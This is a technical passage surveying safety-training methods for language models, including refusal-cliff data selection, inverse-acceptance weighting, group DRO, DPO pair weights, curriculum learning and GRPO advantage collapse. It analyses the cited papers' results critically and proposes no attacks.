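Training examples can also be chosen using the model's internal activations. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small linear classifier that estimates how likely a model is to refuse from its activations at one token. In several reasoning models, this refusal score rose during the chain of thought and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

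Their selection method scores each training example by how far its refusal score falls from its peak during the reasoning to the end. An example that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7 and is a good candidate. One that stays at 0.1 throughout scores zero, even if the model always answers it harmfully. The method therefore finds prompts that the model seems to recognise as harmful but answers anyway. It would miss the role-play if the model treated it as ordinary fiction.

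Yin and colleagues chose 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples this way and fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, one based on Llama (8B) and one on Qwen (7B). The table shows attack success rates.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Everything | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
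| Keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Refusal cliff | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The paper's summaries of this result are slightly inconsistent. The abstract gives the selected share as 1.7%, which fits 700 of 40,000, but the introduction gives 1.3%. The introduction also reports attack success below 5%, but the table shows rates from 3% to 6%. Yin and colleagues call the safety gains comparable to those from training on everything, but the remaining attack success is two to six times as high as with full training.

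The smaller dataset preserved more reasoning ability. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points after training on it, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 points after training on all the examples.

The comparison doesn't include a run on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it's hard to tell how much the selection contributed. Since ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to make s1.1-7B answer most harmful prompts safely, any 700 reasonable refusals might produce most of the effect here too.

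### Inverse-acceptance weights with a cap

Weighting keeps every example but changes how much it counts. Suppose the developer pools all accepted answers, so that easy prompts supply most of them. Giving each answer a weight of one over its prompt's acceptance rate removes this advantage. Some of these weights will be very large, so the developer can add a cap $c$:

$$w(x) = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha(x)},\; c\right).$$

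The expected contribution of a prompt in the one-logit model is then

$$\alpha\,w\,(1-\alpha) = \min(1,\; c\,\alpha)\,(1-\alpha).$$

With a cap of $c$, prompts with an acceptance rate of at least $1/c$ get the same weight as under the normalised loss. Harder prompts get $c$ times their weight under the unnormalised loss. A cap of 1 gives the unnormalised loss for every prompt, and raising the cap moves the objective toward the normalised one.

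The cap introduces bias because the hardest prompts get less weight than the developer intended, but it reduces variance because one lucky safe answer can no longer dominate the update. The next table shows both effects for the role-play, assuming 30 sampled answers per prompt and an acceptance rate known from other samples. The intended weight is 0.99, and the typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and noise.

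| Cap | Role-play's expected weight | Share among the three prompts | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 11% | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 27% | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 55% | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

With a cap of 100 there is no bias, but the noise is almost twice the size of the signal. This is because 30 samples usually contain no safe answer, and when they do contain one, it gets a weight of 100. For a prompt with $K$ sampled answers, the cap that minimises the typical error is

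$$c = \frac{K}{K\alpha + 1 - \alpha}.$$

For the role-play, this is about 23 with 30 samples and 75 with 300, so a developer who samples more can set a higher cap.

The calculation treats the role-play as the only prompt of its kind. If a dataset has 100 such role-plays and they all push the parameters in the same direction, their noise averages out but the bias doesn't, and the best cap rises to about 97. If they push in unrelated directions, the best cap stays near 23. A low cap is therefore most useful for hard prompts that are few or unlike each other.

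Developers often estimate the acceptance rate from the same $K$ samples that supply the training answers. A prompt with any accepted answer then has an estimated rate of at least $1/K$, so its weight is at most $K$, and a cap above $K$ has no effect. Without a cap, the weighting amounts to averaging over each prompt's accepted answers, which is the "at least one of $K$" rule.

A cap also limits the damage from guard errors. Without one, if the guard wrongly accepts a harmful answer to the role-play, that answer gets a weight of 100, as much as 90 safe answers to the blunt request combined.

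### Weights that change during training

Instead of setting weights in advance, the developer can raise the weight of whatever the model currently does worst on. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this for groups of examples. It minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_i q_i f_i(\theta),$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on group $i$, and the $q_i$ are sampling probabilities that sum to one.

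*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses group DRO in safety training. At each step, a sampler picks group $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the model trains on examples from that group. The sampler then multiplies $q_i$ by $\exp(\eta f_i/q_i)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Dividing by $q_i$ compensates for how rarely the sampler picks low-probability groups.

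Suppose two groups start with equal probabilities, their losses are 2.0 and 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The odds of sampling the first group grow by about 16% per step on average, so after ten steps it gets roughly 82% of the samples. If its loss later falls below the second group's, sampling shifts back toward the second group.

Chen and colleagues group examples by how easily the model forgets them, rather than by acceptance rate, because they want refusals to survive when a customer later fine-tunes the model. To find vulnerable examples, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. An example counts as vulnerable if the model answered it safely at the start and harmfully at any later check. A prompt can therefore have a high acceptance rate after safety training and still be in the vulnerable group.

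The paper attributes uneven forgetting to "gradient starvation", in which the larger group of examples dominates the gradient and the model learns the smaller group poorly. The evidence is indirect. Vulnerable examples are often underrepresented in the data, and their loss rises more when the model's parameters are perturbed. The training method therefore also perturbs the parameters, so that the model learns refusals that withstand small changes to them.

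In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on 2,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned on a sentiment-classification task with 10% harmful data. The table shows how often the final model gave harmful answers.

| Safety training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Full method | 20.0% |
| Full method without groups | 26.4% |
| Sampling only vulnerable examples | 29.3% |
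| Sampling only the other examples | 34.0% |
| Fixed sampling by inverse group frequency | 28.6% |

About half of the improvement remains without the groups, and that half presumably comes from the perturbations. The adaptive sampler did much better than fixed inverse-frequency sampling, the closest method here to inverse-acceptance weights. However, fixed sampling also did worse than using no groups. Either fixed balancing did harm, or those two runs differed in something else, such as their use of perturbations.

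The benefit extends beyond one customer dataset. Across four fine-tuning tasks, the full method reduced the average share of harmful answers from 34.5% to 24.8%. Using the vulnerable group identified with Llama 2 also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's share, from 33.1% to 22.1%.

If a developer applied group DRO to acceptance-rate bands using the ordinary loss, the sampler might keep selecting prompts with long refusals. The earlier comparison of loss shares showed that this loss depends mostly on an answer's length and wording. Updating the sampler with each band's current harmful rate would avoid this problem, but would require sampling and judging new answers during training.

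*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also uses hardness weights, but in reinforcement learning. Its method, DR-IRL (originally called HAIR), multiplies GRPO's advantages by a hardness coefficient. One part of the coefficient rises as the model's answer becomes less similar to a reference refusal. The other depends on the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers, averaged over a category of harm. The paper calls prompts with dissimilar answers "easier", but the formula gives them more weight, and they are probably the hard ones in the sense used here.

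The reweighting is mild. Its similarity part is $\sigma(\delta)/\sigma(\bar\delta)$, where $\delta$ is one minus the similarity and $\bar\delta$ is its category average. If $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, no prompt can get more than 1.46 times the weight of another in its category. Adding the coefficient still raised the StrongREJECT safety score from 0.89 to 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.60 to 0.88 on Qwen-2-7B. This narrow range of weights seems unlikely to explain all of the Qwen gain. With DPO on the Llama model, the same weights raised the score from 0.51 to 0.58.

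### How DPO weights its pairs

DPO also has weights that change during training, and they come from the loss itself. The quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, called $h$ here, is $\beta$ times a difference: the log of the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected one's, minus the same quantity for the reference model.

The loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$, and its derivative with respect to $h$ is $-\sigma(-h)$. By the chain rule, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

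$$\beta\,\sigma(-h)\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right].$$

The factor $\sigma(-h)$ is the pair's weight. It is 0.98 at $h=-4$, 0.5 at $h=0$ and 0.02 at $h=4$, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly ($h<0$) gets more weight than one it ranks correctly.

However, "wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. Before the first step, the trained model and the reference are identical, so $h$ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The blunt request and the role-play therefore start with the same weight, whatever their acceptance rates. Weights diverge only as the model learns some pairs faster than others.

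The weight can also shrink too soon. Suppose that, for the role-play, the reference model assigns the harmful answer $e^{60}$ times the probability of the refusal, which is possible for long answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, $h$ reaches 4 once training has reduced this ratio to $e^{20}$. The harmful answer is still far more likely than the refusal, but the pair's weight has dropped to 0.02. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, make the related criticism that DPO stops raising the safe answer's probability soon after it exceeds the harmful answer's. Their alternative keeps a constant weight on the safe answer and lowers the harmful answer's probability through a separate term.

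Training only on low-$h$ pairs might make sense if they get the largest gradients. Research on general preference data, which compares answers for overall quality instead of safety, has produced opposite results.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) computed $h$ for each pair using a separate preference-trained model and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. Training on these pairs beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of comparisons.

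*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the hardest pairs makes models worse. The researchers trained models on half the data and measured the DPO loss on the other half. A high loss means a low $h$, so the high-loss pairs they dropped were the kind that Qi and colleagues kept. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset both groups used, was part of a method that raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

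Gao and colleagues also found that flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, so mislabeling was probably not the main problem. Larger models benefited from more of the difficult data, and the best share of pairs to train on rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model. The researchers conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity. The gain came mainly from removing those pairs, since shuffling the easier ones worked about as well as sorting them by difficulty.

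The two groups used different models to score difficulty. This may explain part of the conflict, but neither paper settles whether it does. Refusing may be easier than judging which of two good answers is better, so small models might handle hard safety pairs more easily. They could still struggle to tell a harmful role-play from a harmless one.

### Starting with the easiest pairs

Curriculum learning presents examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested it with DPO on three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). The models' safety training had been removed, so they started out answering most harmful requests.

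The data first needed cleaning because in one popular safety dataset, 82% of the "chosen" answers were unsafe, and in another, 87% of the "rejected" answers were safe. Keeping only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

To score difficulty, they sampled one answer $\hat y$ to each prompt from the untrained model and compared it with the two answers in the pair:

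$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_c}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_r}),$$

where $e$ is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. If the sampled answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the refusal and 0.3 to the harmful answer, the margin is 0.5 and the pair is easy. A negative margin marks a hard pair.

The Staged-Competence method sorts the pairs by margin, splits them into three equal buckets, and trains the model on the easiest bucket first. Within each bucket, the model trains on a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows to include roughly $\sqrt{t/T}$ of the bucket at step $t$ of a $T$-step stage. Half the bucket is available a quarter of the way through the stage, and about 71% halfway through. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model.

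Replacing the reference resets $h$ to zero, so every pair's weight returns to 0.5. This fits the training curves, where the gap between safe and harmful answers jumps at each new stage.

Kumar and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary DPO and with partial versions, using three random seeds. The harmful-answer rates below are averages over AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI, three sets of harmful requests. The last column averages results across the three models for two attacks, one that forces the model to start with a harmful opening and one that adds an optimized string of characters.

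| Method | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Mean | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, shuffled | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Growing pool only | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Stages with new references, shuffled within each | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% | 15.7% |

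The gains are large, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts stayed below 2%. But XSTest prompts are mostly short, so this doesn't rule out refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, which the Gupta models handled badly. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 1 to 3 points.

On a noisier dataset about four times as large, Staged-Competence reduced harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. On the original models, which still had their safety training, ordinary DPO already left few harmful answers, and the largest further reduction was from 6.7% to 3.8%.

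Order alone accounts for only part of the effect. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard reduced harmful answers by 4.2 points on average, compared with 9.6 points for the growing pool. The growing pool also changes how often each pair appears. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool at time $d^2T$, and from then on its chance of being drawn is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t/T}$. If the draws are uniform, its expected number of draws relative to the average is

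$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 2(1-d).$$

The easiest pair appears twice as often as the average pair, and the hardest almost never appears. Over five epochs, a pair in the hardest tenth would appear about once every two runs, while an average pair would appear five times. The strongest single component of the curriculum therefore nearly leaves out the hardest pairs, and leaving them out helped in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

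Staged-Competence reduces this problem because each bucket gets the same total number of draws, but the hardest pairs within each bucket still appear rarely. Resetting the reference may also help simply by letting the model move further from its starting point. Isolating the effect of order would require a hard-to-easy version of the same method and a version with randomly filled buckets, but the five methods compared include neither.

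### Hardest prompts or easiest first?

Gupta and colleagues trained safer models by favouring hard prompts, and Kumar and colleagues did so by starting with easy ones. The two groups' experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Supervised fine-tuning on one safe answer | DPO on a safe and a harmful answer |
| Starting model | Safety-trained; about 10–12% harmful answers on the training pool | Safety removed; 73–94% harmful answers on the test sets |
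| Measure of difficulty | Share of 64 answers judged harmful | One answer's similarity to the safe and harmful texts |
| Main comparison | Hardest half or random half | Staged, easy-to-hard training or shuffled DPO |
| Order of the favoured run | Hardest first | Easiest first |

The starting models probably matter most. A prompt near the bottom of the hard half in Gupta and colleagues' work draws a harmful answer about once in ten attempts. The models in Kumar and colleagues' work answered most harmful requests, so even many of their "easy" pairs may have had lower acceptance rates than that prompt. Both results are compatible with a preference for intermediate difficulty. Gupta and colleagues removed prompts that the model almost always answered safely and the few that it never answered safely. The growing pool mostly avoids the pairs at the hard end.

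Margin and acceptance rate may not identify the same prompts as difficult. A margin based on one sampled answer is noisy, and it can be low because the model words its refusals differently from the dataset. Such a prompt would be easy by acceptance rate. Nobody seems to have reported how closely the two measures agree on safety data.

Supervised fine-tuning on one safe answer gives a hard prompt a large weight from the first step, whereas DPO starts with equal weights. An easy-to-hard order might therefore help under DPO but leave the hardest prompts undertrained under supervised fine-tuning if the learning rate decays. With a cosine schedule and a single pass through the data, the second half of the examples gets only about 18% of the total step size.

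For a model that is already mostly safe, it seems reasonable to leave out prompts it never fails on, since they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The evidence for any particular order is weaker, so shuffling is a sensible default. A developer could test both choices by training on the hardest half of the prompts and on a random half, each in shuffled and easy-to-hard order, with a constant learning rate and several seeds. Comparing the four setups at equal rates of false refusal would show whether selection or order makes the model safer or only more inclined to refuse.

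## Reinforcement learning when every sampled answer is unsafe

Choosing, weighting and ordering prompts can help only if training has a safe answer to learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer can make sure each prompt has one before training starts. In GRPO, the model writes a new group of answers each time a prompt comes up, and if all of them are unsafe, the prompt contributes nothing to that update.

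### How GRPO scores a group

Let $r_1, \dots, r_G$ be the rewards of the $G$ answers in a group. GRPO gives each answer an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

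Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, and one answer in a group of eight is safe. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the safe answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each unsafe answer has an advantage of −0.38. If four answers are safe, each safe answer has an advantage of 1 and each unsafe answer has an advantage of −1. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that the squared advantages add up to the same total in both groups, so a group with one safe answer gives as large a signal as a group with four.

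If all eight answers are unsafe, or all eight are safe, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. GRPO therefore treats a prompt that the model always answers harmfully the same as one it always answers safely. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this advantage collapse and note that loss curves and accuracy can look normal while it happens.

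### The chance of a mixed group

A group is uniform if all $G$ answers are safe, which has probability $\alpha^G$, or if all are unsafe, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1 - \alpha^G - (1-\alpha)^G.$$

The table gives this chance for the three phishing prompts, along with the role-play's share of the expected gradient in the one-logit model.

| Group size | Blunt request, α = 0.9 | Translation, α = 0.3 | Role-play, α = 0.01 | Role-play's gradient share |
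|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 94% | 8% | 4% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100% | 47% | 8% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% |

With groups of eight, the role-play gets about a third of the share that GRPO's large-group weight would give it. A small group rarely contains more than one safe answer to such a prompt. It contains one with probability about $G\alpha$, and the resulting update has size $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the expected weight is about $\alpha\sqrt{G-1}$. This is proportional to the acceptance rate $\alpha$, as under the unnormalised loss, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer favours harder prompts.

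At an acceptance rate of 0.01, a group must contain 69 answers to have an even chance of including both accepted and rejected ones, and at 0.001 it must contain 693. Aphale and Liu calculate that with groups of eight, the answers in most groups either all succeed or all fail once the success rate drops below 0.083.

### How often groups are uniform

Uniform groups are common in mathematics training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of 16 answers. Every answer was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted both all-wrong and all-correct groups in a run with groups of eight. Together they made up 59% of training steps, and the share rose as training went on.

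For safety training, the most direct evidence comes from *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts using plain GRPO with a yes-or-no safety reward. In half of the eight-answer groups, every answer was unsafe.

A model that starts out mostly safe has the opposite problem, because often all of its sampled answers are safe. Gupta and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 5,000 adversarial prompts and sorted them into difficulty bands. If each prompt sits at the middle of its band, roughly 72% of eight-answer groups would be all safe and only about 1% all unsafe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes what may be an extreme case. The model learned nothing from GRPO on a set of 30 prompts, so the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000.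 They suspect that a safety instruction made the model refuse all eight times, but they didn't report the share of uniform groups.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to log the share of uniform groups from the first step. In safety training, it makes sense to log all-safe and all-unsafe groups separately, because only the all-unsafe ones come from prompts where the model still needs to improve.

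A lack of mixed groups may not be the only reason that hard prompts improve slowly. In the mathematics experiments of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), slow-learning problems produced a mixed group in an average of 2.1 steps per run, compared with 5.3 for easy problems. However, 22% of the slow-learning problems produced mixed groups in at least as many steps as the average learnable problem.

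### Why unsafe answers can become more varied

When every advantage is zero, only the regularisation terms in the objective still affect the model. Chen and colleagues use two, the usual KL penalty and an entropy bonus for spreading probability over many answers. They prove that if the model can reach only unsafe answers, all with the same reward, the best it can do is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H},$$

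where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the coefficients of the penalty and the bonus. They set both to 1, so $\gamma$ is one half, and each probability becomes proportional to its square root. If the reference model writes one phishing email 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the new probabilities are 75% and 25%. The answers are more varied but just as harmful. In their experiments, too, the unsafe answers to difficult prompts became more diverse in meaning during training, while the rate of unsafe answers stayed high.

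This result depends on the entropy bonus, which many developers leave out. The version of GRPO in *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system for mathematics, has a KL penalty but no entropy bonus. Without the bonus, $\gamma$ is 1, and the regularisation only pulls the model back toward the reference.

The theorem also assumes that the model has no safe answers. If it instead had one safe answer with probability 1% and one unsafe answer with probability 99%, taking square roots and rescaling would raise the safe answer to about 9%, so the same flattening would make a group with both kinds of answer much more likely. Real models have many answers of each kind, and the effect depends on how the probability is spread among them. Switching off the entropy bonus would be the simplest test of whether it does harm, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a run, and their method keeps the bonus.

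### How Beacon works

Their method, Beacon, adds four components to GRPO. Two of them aim to strengthen the safety signal.

Trajectory filtering sorts a group's answers by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps in advantage. In a group of eight, this drops the two answers in the middle.

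For each harmful prompt, safe reference supervision adds a supervised loss on a safe answer. This loss still has a gradient when all eight sampled answers are unsafe. The reference answers come from the training data of ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' supervised method, in which the model is instructed to refuse and writes its own refusals.

The other two components are meant to preserve helpfulness. A reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scores each answer for safety, utility and honesty. The reward for a harmful prompt is the safety score. For a benign prompt, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores. If a needless refusal scores 0.95 for safety, 0.10 for utility and 0.60 for honesty, its reward is 0.55. Beacon also adds a KL penalty on benign prompts, which keeps the model close to how it answered them before safety training.

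Chen and colleagues trained each model for 4,500 steps with nine prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or 324,000 sampled answers. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. The average error is the mean of the harmful-answer rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak and the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts.

| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | Average error | Reasoning accuracy |
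|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 19.57% | 76.1% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 15.52% | 78.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 12.49% | 78.7% |
| NGRPO | 27.1% | 32.3% | 2.4% | 16.09% | 78.5% |
| GDPO | 28.7% | 31.5% | 1.6% | 16.10% | 77.6% |
| MDP-GRPO | 28.6% | 31.4% | 2.4% | 16.54% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 4.50% | 78.4% |
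| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.88% | 80.6% |

Other researchers developed three variants of GRPO: NGRPO for mathematics, GDPO for multiple rewards, and MDP-GRPO for instructions with several constraints. None of them improved on plain GRPO here.

GPT-6 and human annotators agreed closely on Beacon's average error, which they put at 2.10% and 1.94% respectively. Four automated attacks on 300 HarmBench behaviours succeeded 1.33% of the time on average against Beacon, compared with 6.58% against ThinkSafe and 11.75% against GRPO. These rates are surprisingly low, because the paper's main table shows higher harmful rates for both Beacon and GRPO on HarmBench without any attack. Probably either the attacks were weak or the two tests scored answers differently.

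### How much comes from the reference answers

ThinkSafe trains on the same reference answers without reinforcement learning, so it is a fairer baseline for Beacon than plain GRPO. On Qwen3-8B, Beacon improves on GRPO by 13.6 points, and ThinkSafe alone achieves 11.0 of those points. The comparison gives a different result on the DeepSeek models.

| Average error | Untrained | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
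|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 6.3% |

On both DeepSeek models, plain GRPO beats ThinkSafe, and Beacon beats both methods by a wide margin. Reference answers alone are not enough for these models, and combining them with reinforcement learning seems to help.

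Supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO does much worse than ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B (12.49% against 4.50%), which is odd. The GRPO stage may have undone some of the supervised training, or the supervised stage may have used other data, which the paper doesn't specify. The table may also contain an error, because the combined run has the same harmful rate, 23.24%, on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and 23.24% of WildJailbreak's 2,000 prompts is not a whole number.

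Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with some of Beacon's components removed.

| Components | Average error | XSTest refusals | Safe answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 5.16% | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| Filtering and references | 2.36% | 14.4% | 49.7% |
| All except filtering | 5.42% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| All except references | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| All except separate rewards | 2.04% | 7.8% | 50.3% |
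| All except the benign KL penalty | 2.25% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Full method | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.6% |

Removing the references raises Beacon's error by 2.8 points, to about the level of ThinkSafe. Removing the filtering instead raises the error by 3.5 points, which makes Beacon worse than ThinkSafe even though it still trains on the references.

The run with filtering alone is the hardest to explain. Its error is 5.16%, a third of plain GRPO's, yet filtering can't restore a missing signal, because if all eight advantages are zero, the six that remain are zero too. When the scores differ, filtering changes little. For example, in a group with evenly spaced scores, the two dropped answers account for about 1% of the sum of squared advantages.

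The two runs probably differ in something else, most likely the reward. ArmoRM gives continuous scores, which rarely tie, so it would prevent most advantage collapse without any of Beacon's components. The paper doesn't state whether the plain GRPO baseline used ArmoRM or a yes-or-no reward. A run with ArmoRM scores and none of the four components would show how much the reward matters, but the ablation doesn't include one.

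The ablation has other problems. XSTest refusals should have a weight of one quarter in the average error, so a refusal rate of 14.4% would alone contribute 3.6 points, but the average in that row is only 2.36%. Chen and colleagues also credit the references with doubling the share of safe answers during training, from 24.3% to 49.7%. But the share reaches 50.4% without references, so they aren't necessary for that increase.

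The results are good evidence that Beacon as a whole works better than GRPO or ThinkSafe on these models, but weak evidence about which component is responsible.

### What each remedy does for a hard prompt

Most other remedies for uniform groups come from work on mathematics. The next table shows each type applied to the role-play, with groups of eight unless the row gives another number.

| Remedy | Chance that the role-play produces an update | Effect of an all-unsafe group |
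|---|---|---|
| Discard uniform groups | 8% | None |
| Use groups of 64 | 47% | None |
| Sample until one answer is safe, up to 300 | 95% | None |
| Grade answers on a scale | Nearly 100% | Moves the model toward the least unsafe answers |
| Penalise all-unsafe groups | 100% | Moves the model away from the sampled answers |
| Add a reference answer | 100% | Moves the model toward a safe answer |

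**Discarding uniform groups.** *DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which drops uniform groups and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Dynamic sampling makes each update less noisy, but it doesn't help hard prompts relative to others. The dropped groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so the role-play's expected share stays at 4%.

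Dynamic sampling also takes extra samples to fill the batch. In a comparison by He and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, simply dropping uniform groups raised accuracy from 65.0% to 67.1%, while *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling reached 68.3% with 1.8 times as much sampling. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75.

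*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a safety-training method, leaves out prompts that the model always fails or always passes, on the grounds that their gradient is zero. The proof is correct for the sampled group, but a prompt with eight failures may still get a safe answer in the next eight. In 92% of eight-answer tests, the role-play would produce no safe answers and look like a prompt that the model always fails. Leaving out such prompts saves computation, but they are the ones that most need training.

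**Sampling more answers.** *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) argues that most uniform groups come from too few samples. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of the paper's problems in one attempt but 81.3% within 256 attempts. Larger groups would find many of these missed correct answers, but they would also draw extra samples for easy prompts.

Reinforce-Ada gives hard prompts more samples. One version keeps sampling a prompt until it has enough correct answers. Another estimates each prompt's success rate from earlier passes through the data, starting from a prior that keeps the estimate above zero. The prior avoids the main weakness of GVM-RAFT's short trial, which would usually estimate the role-play prompt's acceptance rate as zero. With the same total number of samples, Reinforce-Ada converged up to twice as fast as GRPO.

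*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a more limited version called AERO. It samples eight answers per problem. If all eight are wrong, it samples two more at a time until one is correct or the shared budget runs out. This lowered the share of all-wrong problems from 33.6% to 26.1% on a 1.5B model and from 24.4% to 17.8% on a 7B model. Because AERO also trains on fewer of the sampled answers, total compute fell by about half. Accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 34.5% on the 1.5B model and from 46.9% to 48.0% on the 7B model.

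More sampling does restore the signal on hard prompts, as long as the model sometimes answers them safely.

**Grading answers on a scale.** A reward with a range can rank the answers in an all-unsafe group. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, write the reward as an outcome $O$ plus $\beta$ times a finer score $\Phi$. Its variance within a group is

$$\operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

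If every answer fails, the first and last terms are zero, so the whole signal comes from differences in the finer score. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes a score based on how closely a model's internal activations resemble those that produce its correct answers.

In safety training, the finer score might favour a vague phishing email over a polished one. GRPO would give the vague email a positive advantage and make it more likely, even though it is still harmful. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. If eight unsafe answers have evenly spaced scores from 0.10 to 0.17, the best one gets an advantage of 1.5, the same as if they ran from 0.10 to 0.80. Graded rewards help only if the less harmful answers lead toward safe ones and the differences between scores are more than noise.

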